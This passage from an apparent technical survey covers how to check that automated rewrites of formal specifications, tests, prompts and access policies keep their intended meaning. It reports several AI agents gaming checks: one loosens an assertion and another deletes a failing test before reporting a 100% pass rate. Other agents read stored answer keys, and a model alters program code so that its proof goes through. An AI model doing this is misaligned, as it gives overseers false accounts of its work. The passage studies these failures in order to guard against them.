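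The rate ranks specifications well. Two experienced Java programmers rated 55 specifications for which the rate could be computed, and the rate matched their completeness ratings better than the corresponding Spec-Harness score did. The rate is much less useful to a rewriter. In the letter-case example, correcting the precondition removes one of the two faults but raises the rate only from 0.36 to 0.39.

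Spec-Harness therefore reports four scores. It sets the program's code aside and asks the verifier whether the specification allows particular inputs and outputs:

1. Does the postcondition accept right outputs?
2. Does it reject wrong ones? (If the right answer is 7, the wrong ones include 6, 8 and 0.)
3. Does the precondition admit inputs that the program handles properly?
4. Does it exclude inputs on which the program fails?

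An empty postcondition gets full marks on the first question and zero on the second. The model's letter-case specification scores poorly on the second because it accepts "C" as the result for "b", and it loses marks on the third because it excludes "+".

Misu and colleagues applied these scores to 14,936 specifications that OpenJML had accepted, nearly all of them written by six language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of those outputs contained no specification. In another 5.6%, the model had changed the program, so the proof was about different code. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. The 35.6% figure is rough, because the programmers' judgments of adequacy agreed with that cut-off for only 67 specifications out of 100. The rates also depend heavily on the prompts. About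 a third of the specifications from two published methods lacked a postcondition, compared with 2.6% with FormalBench's prompts.

The worst case in the study was Houdini, an older tool that uses no language model. It generates many candidate conditions from templates and discards those that the verifier refutes. It had the highest pass rate of any approach, with 94.2% on one set of 120 Java methods. But a verifier treats preconditions as assumptions, so it never refutes them, and contradictory ones accumulate. If one precondition requires a number to be positive and another requires it to be negative, no input satisfies both and every proof succeeds. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input tested.

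Better feedback helps somewhat. Misu and colleagues gave coding agents the four scores while they worked, then evaluated the results on separate test cases. With OpenAI's Codex, the share of tasks with an adequate specification rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another. Claude Code improved from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%, though the second gain could be chance. Fewer of Claude Code's specifications passed the verifier (74% instead of 86% on the first benchmark), since a more demanding postcondition is harder to prove, so a team tracking only the pass rate would have missed the improvement and seen a decline.

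The program's behaviour is the standard of correctness for all of these scores. That is reasonable for benchmark programs known to be correct, but if a program had a bug, a specification that perfectly described the buggy behaviour would still get full marks.

### Accepted proofs with little to prove

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, asked how often an accepted proof has a postcondition in it. They rebuilt a published pipeline in which a model writes a program in Dafny, a language with its own verifier, and a compiler turns the result into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten programs for each task in three collections of coding problems. The audit has three levels:

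- Level 1: the verifier accepts the program.
- Level 2: the program has at least one postcondition.
- Level 3: at least one postcondition refers to a condition defined in a separate specification file.

| Problems | Accepted by the verifier | Accepted but no postcondition | Postcondition without a link to the specification file | Passed all three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,625 of 1,640 (99.1%) | 94.7% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
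| LeetCodeDataset | 2,217 of 2,280 (97.2%) | 90.4% | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 9,731 of 10,550 (92.2%) | 89.1% | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The last three columns are shares of the accepted programs. For the roughly nine in ten without a postcondition, the verifier had proved some property, such as that the program always finishes, but not that the answer was right.

The model probably left out postconditions because it copied the example in the pipeline's prompt, which has none, so the omission doesn't show that it weakened its specifications. The example instead lists expected results for a few inputs, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. On HumanEval, 92.6% of the attempts also passed the benchmark's basic tests. But describing the programs as verified was misleading, because it suggests far more than the proofs established.

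Level 3 is a poor test of whether a specification has content, because a useful postcondition written directly into the program, such as "the result is twice the input", fails it, while an almost empty one can pass. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They illustrate the second with `MaxCorrect`, a condition that accepts any result of zero or more from a program that should return the largest number in a list. A program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] passes all three levels. The 94.7% at level 2 is therefore firmer evidence than the 98.1% that had dropped out by level 3.

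Their own pipeline, VCG, rejects any component that fails level 3, and they tested it on two sets of Rust problems. Among programs whose components all passed, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) in one set and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) in the other failed hidden tests. The most likely cause is a specification that missed part of the requirement, although a faulty translation from Dafny to Rust could also cause these failures. In the second set, they also examined the specifications of the 1,316 programs that passed the hidden tests, partly by running each postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 (40.7%) of these programs had specifications that passed the examination, so even when a program was right, its specification was usually not good enough to have caught a wrong one.

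### Specifications that fit the fault

Verification is most useful when nobody knows whether the program is correct. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, not the team that audited SWE-bench patches) studied that situation with 903 faulty and 500 correct C programs, all written by people for programming contests. Three models received the contest's task description and a program, with no hint about whether the program worked, and wrote a specification. Frama-C, a verifier for C, then tried to prove that the program met it.

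A good specification makes the proof fail when the program is faulty, but a nonsensical specification fails too, so a failed proof doesn't show that the specification is good. The researchers therefore converted each specification into checks that run alongside the program, and used up to 40 of the contest's test cases to see whether the checks rejected wrong answers and accepted right ones. They called a specification *misled* if it passed by following the faulty program, and *weak* if it passed because it was too loose to expose the fault.

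| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed specifications for the 903 faulty programs | 490 | 727 | 513 |
| Faithful to the task, so the proof failed as it should | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Proof failed for a bad reason, or unclassifiable | 185 | 459 | 225 |
| Proof succeeded: misled | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Proof succeeded: weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Share of all faulty programs that passed | 9.2% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
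| Share of all correct programs that passed | 14.6% | 25.2% | 15.6% |

Each of the three models wrote faithful specifications for about a quarter of the faulty programs. All three wrote more misled specifications than weak ones, with totals of 111 and 74.

The last two rows show how much evidence a successful proof provides. If half the programs in a batch are faulty, a pass raises the chance that a program is correct from 50% to 61% with GPT-5.4-mini, 67% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 87% with GPT-5.5. For the two weaker models, a proof is therefore only modest evidence that the program does what it is meant to do.

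The split between misled and weak specifications is less reliable than the totals. Once a program has passed its proof, a run-time check should stop it only on an input that breaks the precondition, apart from technical differences between the two tools. The automatic rule labels a passing specification misled if the checks stop more than 40% of the wrong answers or more than 10% of the right ones, and weak otherwise. As written, the rule would therefore label an exact copy of the faulty formula weak, and many of the "misled" specifications may just have preconditions that exclude test inputs. The hand labels are better evidence. People who read 150 of the specifications classed 48 as misled and 27 as weak, so misled specifications again outnumbered weak ones.

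One of the study's examples suggests why a repair loop would tend to keep specifications that copy the code. The task is to count the cells in a diamond that grows by one layer at each step, and a correct program returns $2n(n-1)+1$. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification requiring the same formula, and the proof succeeded at once. Given the task description as well, it followed the description and defined the diamond layer by layer. That specification is closer to what the author asked for, but Frama-C couldn't prove that the two definitions agree. Across the 500 correct programs and three models, 22.7% of specifications passed when the models were given only the code, and 18.5% passed when they were also given the task. A loop that keeps whatever passes will therefore tend to keep the copied formula. If the program had contained $n+1$ by mistake, a copy of that formula would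 have passed just as easily.

Wang and colleagues tried to counter this with a loop that could stop on a *failed* proof if a model judged that the specification matched the task. The models first worked out the requirements without seeing the code, then revised the specification for up to three rounds. The share of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse, apparently because it kept revising specifications that were already right. The tests were limited because the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. They also used contest problems, which should have made the task easier because they come with much clearer descriptions than most software does.

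### Tests edited by the agent that has to pass them

A software test is a small specification of what should happen in one case. An agent allowed to edit its tests can weaken them in the same two ways, by accepting more results or covering fewer cases.

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) documents language-model agents weakening one test and deleting another. The agents wrote and repaired tests for the screens of a large business application. When a test failed, one agent revised it and another ran it again. Such repairs are often legitimate, because a redesigned screen breaks tests that were previously correct. In one group of tests, the original check required a value to equal 5. On the fourth repair, the agent replaced `toBe(5)` with `toBeTruthy()`, which also accepts 6 or the word "error". In another group, a test of page navigation kept failing, and the agent deleted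 it on the seventh retry. The final report gave a 100% pass rate for the tests that remained.

The study covers 300 reports over 126 days, in ten groups of related tests. Seven groups eventually passed, two of them through these edits, so the success rate was 70% by the system's count and 50% by a stricter count that excludes those two. Seven groups is too small a sample to estimate how often this happens in general (the 95% confidence interval for two out of seven is 8% to 64%). Lee studied one system and was the only person to classify the outcomes. Lee writes that the loosened check masked a defect but doesn't describe the defect, so it isn't clear whether the value was wrong or the test was out of date.

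*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) provides contrary evidence on deletion from a much larger sample of 114,134 merged changes to Java projects. Changes made with an agent's help modified and deleted existing tests less often than those made without one, and the odds of deletion were 23% to 49% lower. Because the sample includes only merged changes, it omits any that a reviewer rejected for deleting a test. The comparison also didn't measure whether modified tests had become looser.

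Lee proposes sending a repair to a person whenever it changes what a test checks or reduces the number of tests. A program can easily count tests, but recognising a looser check is harder because a legitimate update to a test also changes what it accepts.

### Freezing the statement

The simplest protection is to let the model change the proof but not what it has to prove. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) does this for Dafny programs. Proving a program with loops usually requires extra annotations, such as a *loop invariant*, a condition that stays true on every pass through the loop. The easiest way for a model to add annotations is to return the whole program with them included, which also lets it alter the rest. In one case, the program set a variable to `a+1` before a loop. The model's invariant didn't always hold with that starting value, so the model changed the value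 to `a`.

DafnyPro checks that the model has changed only the proof annotations. It strips them out with Dafny's own parser, compares what remains with the original, and discards the attempt if anything differs. The model can then add or delete annotations freely, because a bad one can only make the proof fail. With this check and hints about common proof techniques, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proved 86% of the 782 programs in a standard benchmark within ten attempts. The hints brought most of the improvement over earlier methods, but the check ensures that the 86% counts only proofs of the original programs.

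Freezing a specification also preserves its faults. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They blocked edits to the specifications, such as making the postcondition always true. They then read a small sample of the successes, five for each combination of language and source. About 9% of the specifications in the sample were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Where a specification was weak, the models sometimes wrote a trivial program that satisfied it without doing the intended task. These percentages are probably higher than in the whole benchmark, since weak specifications are easier to satisfy and so are overrepresented among the successes. If a frozen specification is instead too demanding, no legitimate proof exists, and the loop runs until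 it exhausts its budget.

When the specification itself needs repair, freezing all of it doesn't help, so something else has to stay fixed. *Bounded Exhaustive Search of Alloy Specification Repairs* (2021) compares two options on 2,209 faulty specifications based on students' work in Alloy, a language for modelling software designs. The repair tool ARepair had to satisfy a fixed set of automatically generated tests. It found passing repairs for 1,751 specifications, but only 197 of those repairs (11%) were correct. Another tool, BeAFix, had to satisfy fixed *assertions*, which are general properties that must hold in every case up to a certain size. It repaired only 1,045 specifications, but all of those repairs were correct.

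BeAFix's perfect record is partly due to the benchmark, which supplied assertions known to be right. According to the paper, results elsewhere will depend on how faithfully the assertions express what the developer wants. The developer also has to specify which part of the specification is certain before BeAFix changes the rest. Someone still has to compare that part with the requirement, either by reading it or having a model translate it back into plain language, because a proof can't make this comparison.

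## Testing whether a rewrite changed behaviour it should have left alone

Most instruction text has no formal meaning that a verifier could check. The practical alternative is to run the system under both the old and new text and look for members of $V$, the situations that the old text handled acceptably and the new text does not. Program repair researchers call their version of this problem patch correctness assessment, which means deciding whether a patch that passes its tests is correct.

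### Telling correct patches from plausible ones

The obvious method is to write more tests. Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, measured how much this helps, using the 189 developer-rated patches mentioned earlier. A majority of raters judged 152 of the patches wrong. DiffTGen, a tool that searches for inputs on which a patch and the project developers' own fix give different outputs, exposed 27 of them. Randoop, which generates tests at random, exposed 31. Together they found 51, about a third. Neither tool rejected a patch that the majority had judged correct, so failing a test was strong evidence that a patch was wrong, but passing was only weak evidence that it was right. Both tools also need a human fix for comparison, which someone repairing a prompt doesn't have.

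Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, do without the human fix. They compare each test's run before and after the patch, on the theory that a good patch changes what happens in the failing tests and leaves the passing ones nearly alone:

1. Generate new inputs that reach the patched code. Nobody knows the right outputs for these, so the method labels each input as passing or failing according to which existing test its run most resembles.
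2. Run every test on the old program and the patched one, and record the order in which statements execute.
3. Measure the distance between the two sequences $a$ and $b$ as
$$1-\frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)|}{\max(|a|,|b|)},$$
where LCS is the longest sequence that one can get from both by deleting statements. Identical runs have distance 0.
4. Reject the patch if any passing test changes by 0.25 or more, or by at least as much as the failing tests do on average.

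One patch to a charting library prevented a crash by skipping the whole drawing routine. All the tests still passed because they checked only that nothing crashed. But a test that drew a chart before the patch drew nothing after it, and comparing the two runs reveals that change.

Among 139 patches from older repair tools, the method rejected 62 of the 110 wrong ones and none of the 29 correct ones. This raised the share of correct patches from 21% to 38%, so most of the remaining patches were still wrong. The method also rejected 16 of 194 correct patches written by people. In ten of those cases, the patched program behaved almost exactly as before but executed different statements.

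The method depends on treating passing and failing tests differently. Xiong and colleagues also tried ranking patches by the average change across all the original tests. To reject the same share of wrong patches that way, they would have had to reject 43% of the correct ones, or 67% if they had ranked patches by the size of the edit.

Other researchers train classifiers on patches that people have labelled. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) first teaches a language model that some changes to code preserve its meaning, for example replacing a "for" loop with an equivalent "while" loop, and then trains it to judge patches. The model classified 88% of 2,274 patches correctly. Judging by the published precision and recall, about half of those patches were correct, and the model approved about 12% of the incorrect ones. By the base-rate formula given earlier, if only one patch in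 ten were correct, fewer than half of the patches it approved would be correct.

Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, object to this kind of evaluation. Researchers often assemble their collections from many experiments, or add human-written patches to balance them, so the mix is unlike what a developer would see. Williams and colleagues instead used patches that repair tools had produced under the same conditions and time limits. They tried six detectors, two each using static analysis, dynamic testing and learned classifiers, and counted how many patches a developer would have to read before reaching a correct one. Picking patches at random outperformed the detectors in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector.

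One reason is that there are usually few patches to sort. In an earlier experiment with ten repair tools, the median number of distinct patches per tool and bug was two, and a developer can read both. A prompt repair loop, however, typically offers one new prompt, which somebody has to accept or reject. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust a detector's accuracy when it is measured on a balanced collection.

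*Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites one study in which passing the tests correlated strongly with correctness, and another that found overfitting less of a problem than researchers had assumed. Both findings are plausible for tools whose proposals are mostly right, but they don't help anyone find the wrong proposals that still pass.

### Running both prompts on the same inputs

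The before-and-after comparison needs some adapting for prompts. A model words nearly every reply differently, so a word-by-word comparison would flag everything, much as Xiong and colleagues' method flagged human patches that took a different route to the same result. It makes more sense to compare what the assistant *did* (the tool it called, the file it sent, the decision it gave) and then read the replies in which the decision or the information differs. A workable procedure is:

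1. Collect inputs from ordinary use, and write extra ones for each rule that matters.
2. Run the old prompt twice on each input and the new prompt once, with the same model and settings.
3. Compare the new prompt's behaviour with the old prompt's, and the old prompt's two runs with each other.
4. Sort the differences between old and new.

| Old behaviour | New behaviour | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
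| unacceptable | acceptable | wanted |
| acceptable | acceptable, but different | harmless |
| acceptable | unacceptable | harmful, a member of $V$ |
| unacceptable | unacceptable in another way | failed repair |

The second run of the old prompt measures random variation. Suppose both prompts give an unacceptable reply 5% of the time on every input, so the rewrite has changed nothing. With 300 inputs and one run of each prompt, about 14 inputs will have an acceptable old reply and an unacceptable new one ($300\times0.95\times0.05$). Comparing the two runs of the old prompt will also give about 14. Only an excess over that number is evidence against the rewrite.

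Finding *which* inputs got worse takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misbehaviour from 5% to 15% on a single input, at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 140 runs of each prompt. Running every input once and repeating only the suspicious ones saves money, but it will miss inputs on which the new prompt misbehaves occasionally.

*Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report on updating the instructions of a personal health assistant called Kicker, describes a test in which the owner asks the assistant to deal with a routine inbox. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, which here means only changes to the prompt.) One email contains a blood-pressure reading and a change of medication, and another asks for the visit summary to go to an outside benefits processor. Under one updated prompt, the assistant drafted a message disclosing private health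 details in two runs out of three. A tester who ran the case once could easily have missed it. After a repair, all three runs were clean, but an assistant that still drafted such a message in one run out of three would pass all three runs about 30% of the time.

Sorting the differences takes judgement, and a model judge can badly misjudge which ones matter most. In one of Wahi's compliance suites, a clause contained an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The assistant flagged the term, but the model judge marked this as a failure because the assistant had not flagged the semicolon. People have trouble too. Wang and colleagues could not classify 51 SWE-bench patches as right or wrong.

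### What 300 clean comparisons establish

Suppose a reviewer draws 300 inputs at random from ordinary use, compares the two prompts on each and finds no harmful difference. If the true rate of harmful differences is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For any large sample of $n$ clean inputs, the limit is roughly $3/n$. An assistant that handles 10,000 requests a month could still produce nearly 100 new harmful replies in that time.

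This calculation assumes that future requests will resemble the sample and that the reviewer recognises every harmful difference. If the reviewer catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 1.2%. Running 100 inputs three times each gives 300 comparisons but still tests only 100 inputs, so if the harmful differences are concentrated in a few particular inputs, the limit is closer to 3%.

Rare rules are a bigger problem. If a rule matters in one request out of 1,000, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no such request is

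$$0.999^{300}\approx 0.74.$$

About three times in four, then, a rewriter could delete the rule and the comparison would contain nothing to show it. The sample would need 2,995 inputs for a 95% chance of including even one relevant case, and one case is poor evidence about how reliably the assistant follows the rule. The remedy is to write cases for the rule on purpose:

| Cases where the rule applies, all clean | Highest plausible rate of breaking the rule | Random inputs needed, on average, to find that many |
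|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 59,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 299,000 |

Testing 40 rules with 59 cases each takes 2,360 cases, which is a lot to write but far fewer than 59,000 random inputs. Being 95% confident about all 40 limits at once takes 131 cases per rule. The percentages apply only to the kinds of case someone thought to write, so 59 variations on one email show little about a rule that also covers phone calls. Each rule also needs cases where it should not apply, or a prompt that refuses everything will pass.

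An author who has targeted cases still needs the random sample. Targeted cases cover written rules, but users also rely on behaviour that no rule mentions, such as the travel adviser's unprompted warnings about visas. Only ordinary traffic is likely to include examples of that behaviour.

### Held-out cases, and why the topics must differ

A comparison is most informative if the rewriter has never seen the test cases. Wu and colleagues recommend recording exactly what the repair tool had access to, because hiding a test's contents is not enough if the tool still receives the result. They would withhold both until the tool has produced its final candidate. They also point out that if the same model wrote the patch and a new test, both may reflect the same misreading of the task.

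Test cases that resemble training cases can also leak information. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. A wrong answer scored zero. A correct one was scored on whether the links existed, the sources were relevant and supported the claims, and the citations were numbered correctly. GEPA rewrote the agent's two prompts using 24 training tasks and picked the best version on 24 validation tasks. The final test had 500 tasks on 254 topics. All questions based on the same article went into the same set, so no topic appeared in more than one set and an answer copied into the prompt could not help on the final test.

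Lumer and colleagues repeated the whole optimization three times:

| Optimization run | Gain on the 24 validation tasks | Gain on the 500 held-out tasks | Held-out tasks better / worse / unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 | 287 / 147 / 66 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 | 348 / 113 / 39 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 | 309 / 145 / 46 |

The held-out gains are real (the 95% confidence interval for the first run is 0.051 to 0.107), but that run's validation gain was 2.6 times its held-out gain.

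Memorisation did not cause the exaggerated gain in the first run, even though nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions and their answers. On the 24 training questions, the optimized prompt gained only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. Lumer and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to choosing a winner on a small, noisy sample, and a rough calculation supports them. Their published effect size implies that a gain measured on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. If six new candidates were equally good and their errors were independent, the best-looking one would appear about 0.08 better than it was, compared with the actual exaggeration of 0.123.

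The answer key still matters for preserving the author's intent. One of its entries gives a central bank's policy date, which an agent could keep repeating after the date had changed. The key made no visible difference to the score, so a score-based gate could not flag it for removal, and someone had to read the prompt to find it.

The 147 tasks that got worse deserve as much attention as the average. Some will have got worse by chance, and a second run of the original prompt would show how many. But a rewrite can raise the average substantially while hurting many individual cases, and the average alone doesn't show this.

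Lumer and colleagues also tried giving the rewriter a single number as feedback instead of separate comments on links, relevance and support. Over two runs, the average validation score rose by 0.040, but the score on 120 held-out tasks fell by 0.021, so checking only the validation score would have made the rewrites look like an improvement. Testing on held-out tasks can't detect errors in the scoring itself, and the judge of factual support agreed with a human on only 80% of 45 citations.

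### Limits on the size of an edit

Some repair loops limit how much an edit can change, because a smaller change to the text may do less damage. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured how much models change beyond what a repair needs. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working Python functions and asked models to fix them. Undoing the planted bugs gives a known minimal fix. In one case that fix changes a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and its version passed the same five tests.

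The paper's main measure is the fraction of the code that the model changed minus the fraction that the minimal fix changes. It averaged 0.195 across 50 model settings. When the request also told the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average fell to 0.131 and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the instruction probably helped here.

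The larger edits often changed more than style. Zhu and colleagues labelled the 530 test-passing repairs with the most excess editing from five models, using categories that GPT-5.5 had drawn up. In 34.7% of them, the model had changed the function's outputs, its side effects, or whether it altered its inputs. This figure applies only to the most heavily edited repairs. Near-minimal repairs almost never received any of the over-editing labels.

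These tasks favour small edits by design, because each function was correct until the researchers broke it. Xiong and colleagues used real bugs and found that both correct and incorrect patches came in all sizes. Faulty prompts are probably more like real bugs. A prompt that never mentioned shipping costs needs a new sentence about them, but the smallest edit that passes the checks may well be to delete a rule. The minimal-change version of PrefPO also gave no clear advantage.

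*POaaS*, which edits individual requests before a small model answers them, has stricter limits than most optimizers. If simple measures suggest that a request is already well written, it leaves the request alone. Otherwise it rejects any edit that changes the wording or length too much, or that loses a name, number or quotation. If no edit survives, it sends the original. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, average accuracy on three sets of questions rose from 63.7% to 66.0%. Three ordinary optimizers lowered it to between 48.8% and 59.8%, though they had to write their prompts with the same small model, which their designers did not intend. The questions all have right answers, so the results don't show whether the edits kept the user's meaning. Still, leaving good prompts alone and falling back on the original are sensible in any repair loop.

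None of these rules controls behaviour directly, as Wahi's distinction between limits on text and limits on behaviour implies. In Wahi's logs, four test cases kept timing out because the prompt told the assistant to read a reference file when it had no tools to do so. An instruction to skip such calls, added below the original order, fixed two of the cases. Nearly the same instruction fixed all four when it was placed at the top with a statement that it took priority. A measure of wording would hardly distinguish the two versions.

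A limit on the average change in the assistant's replies does target behaviour, but it can miss changes in rare situations. A rewrite that changes behaviour in only one situation out of 1,000 may barely move the average, so it could pass even if that situation is the reason for the rule.

### PROCTOR's gates

Wahi's guarded loop for contract and compliance review, called PROCTOR, combines several of these checks, largely in response to the incidents described earlier. A proposed patch to a prompt goes through them in order of cost:

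1. Mechanical checks reject a patch that adds more than one example, or makes more than two edits to the instructions (five if the diagnosing model has called for a restructuring). They also reject one that tells the assistant to read files, browse or run commands, or that breaks the prompt's format or changes the required output.
2. A grading model reads the patch and judges, among other things, whether it states a general rule or just memorises a test case.
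3. A rerun of the training cases decides whether the patch stays, under the pass-rate rule given earlier.

The mechanical checks take precedence over the grading model because, as Wahi reasons, a rewriter can learn to write persuasively for a model, but persuasive writing has no effect on a program that counts edits.

PROCTOR also holds out a fixed set of cases for the whole run. The models that diagnose, write and grade patches never receive these cases, and the coordinating agent receives only their overall pass rate. If the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, PROCTOR records a warning but doesn't block the patch, because the acceptance rule uses only the training cases.

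Another check is meant to catch cheating. In early tests, agents with access to files found stored answer keys and scored 100% on a suite where their honest score was 68%. The suite happened to include a case whose answer key was absurd. To pass it, an agent had to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest agent would do that, so passing the case revealed the cheating. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and treats a perfect score as grounds for an audit.

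Over roughly 50 iterations on ten suites, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| Patch told the assistant to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Patch added too many examples | 2 |
| Patch replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed the impossible case | 1 |

The grading model had approved all six patches that lowered the pass rate, including one that took a suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the cases therefore revealed serious damage that reading the patches had missed. The two rejections for too many examples look more like a clerical error, since the rewriter's instructions allowed three examples and the check allowed one.

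The 13 events can't serve as an error rate because they include only what the gates caught, and nobody counted the harmful patches that got through. The samples are also too small to reveal many of those patches. Seven of the ten suites have fewer than 20 cases, and PROCTOR skips the held-out set for suites that small. For larger suites, the held-out set usually has four to eight cases. Even if all eight pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%.

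Wahi acknowledges that PROCTOR has no mechanical way to handle a judge that ranks a semicolon above a three-year commitment, or one that fails a correct explanation for using the wrong words. The rewriter gets up to three attempts to pass the grading model and has access to the grader's earlier objections, so a patch accepted on the third try may satisfy the grader without being better than the earlier ones.

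A case-by-case comparison would catch rewrites that break as many cases as they fix, which the pass-rate rule lets through, but it takes a lot of computation. In one run on the 100-case suite, diagnosing the failures and writing and grading the patch took about 15,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while running the cases took about 45 million. Repeating each case to allow for random variation multiplies the 45 million by the number of repeats.

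### When to keep the old prompt

*Safe Personal RSI* has a more demanding adoption rule. It runs the current instructions and the proposed ones on the same cases, repeats the failures to confirm them, and temporarily undoes individual changes to find the one responsible. It allows at most two repairs per attempt. To replace the current instructions, a new version must meet all of these conditions:

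- Each version has completed at least five test runs.
- The worst category of violation, such as unauthorised disclosure or misleading reports, has a risk score of at most 0.1, and no higher than under the current instructions.
- Usefulness has not fallen, or success is within a set tolerance and the cost is lower.
- The proposed update never caused a confirmed failure in a case designated as unauthorised disclosure. Such a failure rules the update out even if a repair has since fixed it.

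If no version qualifies, the assistant keeps its current instructions. Under this rule, unlike Wahi's pass-rate rule, no amount of well-handled email can make up for a confirmed leak. A version that fixes one less serious failure but introduces another in the same category could still be accepted.

The developers tested the rule on two deliberately risky edits. One encouraged the assistant to take more initiative. The other, a "stress" edit, also pressed it to empty the inbox, share mailbox details on request and stop asking questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, in 140 runs where an outsider tried to misdirect the assistant with a message.

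| Policy | Runs with a violation, of 140 |
|---|---|
| Keep the initial instructions | 21 |
| Add a handwritten rule about the owner's authority | 17 |
| Adopt the initiative edit untested | 39 |
| Adopt the stress edit untested | 55 |
| Test, try to repair, and adopt only if the rule allows | 21 (both edits rejected) |

Across three models, the procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts, 12 because of risk and eight because of lost usefulness. Rejection is the desired result for edits like these, but it doesn't show how often the procedure would reject a harmless improvement. The handwritten rule had the fewest violations on Qwen3-14B and took much less effort.

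Repairs built from fixed templates failed all 20 times. In a separate test with GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model's repair of the stress edit reduced violations from 9 of 84 runs to none and raised safe task completion from 78 of 87 runs to all 87. A handwritten rule did equally well here too. The 84 runs came from 28 cases repeated three times. Finding no violations limits the violation rate to about 3.5% if the runs are treated as 84 separate trials, but only to about 10% if they are treated as 28 situations.

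The developers state that their adoption rule gives no statistical guarantee of safety, and its minimum of five runs is low. An assistant that misbehaves in one run out of ten will complete five runs without a violation 59% of the time.

The tests are weakest at detecting the damage a safety repair is most likely to do, which is to make the assistant refuse things its owner has permitted. Only one of the 29 cases checks that the assistant will still share health information when the owner has authorised it, and the assistant did so in all three runs with the repaired prompt. If the repair had made it refuse in other situations where the owner had given permission, the benchmark would not have revealed these new violations.

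## Proving equivalence, and translating back to compare meanings

Running an old text and a new one compares them only on the inputs tested. Access policies allow a stronger comparison because the policy language defines exactly what every rule means. A solver can check all possible requests and either prove that two policies always make the same decisions or produce a request on which they differ.

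The technique is well established. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) traces its development over two decades, from Margrave, an early tool for analysing the effects of policy changes, to Amazon's in-house tool Zelkova and the analyser for Cedar, a policy language Amazon has made public.

### Two questions for a solver

Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, explain the method. Each rule becomes a formula that is true for exactly the requests it matches. Since a request needs a matching "allow" rule $A_i$ and no matching "deny" rule $D_j$, the formula for the whole policy is

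$$(A_1 \vee A_2 \vee \dots) \wedge \neg(D_1 \vee D_2 \vee \dots).$$

The solver compares the old policy, $O$, with the new one, $N$, by looking for a request that satisfies $N \wedge \neg O$, which would be newly allowed, and for one that satisfies $O \wedge \neg N$, which would be newly refused.

| Newly allowed request | Newly refused request | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| none exists | none exists | the policies are equivalent |
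| found | none exists | the new policy is more permissive |
| none exists | found | the new policy is less permissive |
| found | found | each policy allows something the other refuses |

Suppose a company's policy has two rules. The first allows members of the payroll group to read the salary table, and the second denies every request from a contractor. Let $p$ mean that the requester is in the payroll group, $s$ that the request is to read the salary table, and $c$ that the requester is a contractor. Then $O = p \wedge s \wedge \neg c$.

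One rewriter merges the rules into "allow payroll members who are not contractors to read the salary table". The merged rule's formula has the same three conditions as the original, so a request on which the policies differ would have to meet all three and also fail one. No such request can exist, which proves the policies equivalent.

Another rewriter keeps both rules but changes the second to "deny every request from a contractor who is not in the payroll group". Now

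$$N = p \wedge s \wedge \neg(c \wedge \neg p) = p \wedge s,$$

because nobody in the payroll group can match the new "deny" rule. No request is newly refused, but $N \wedge \neg O$ reduces to $p \wedge s \wedge c$, so a contractor in the payroll group can now read the salaries. The "deny" rule still looks strict, but it no longer blocks anything that the first rule allows. The owner can judge the solver's counterexample without having to understand either policy.

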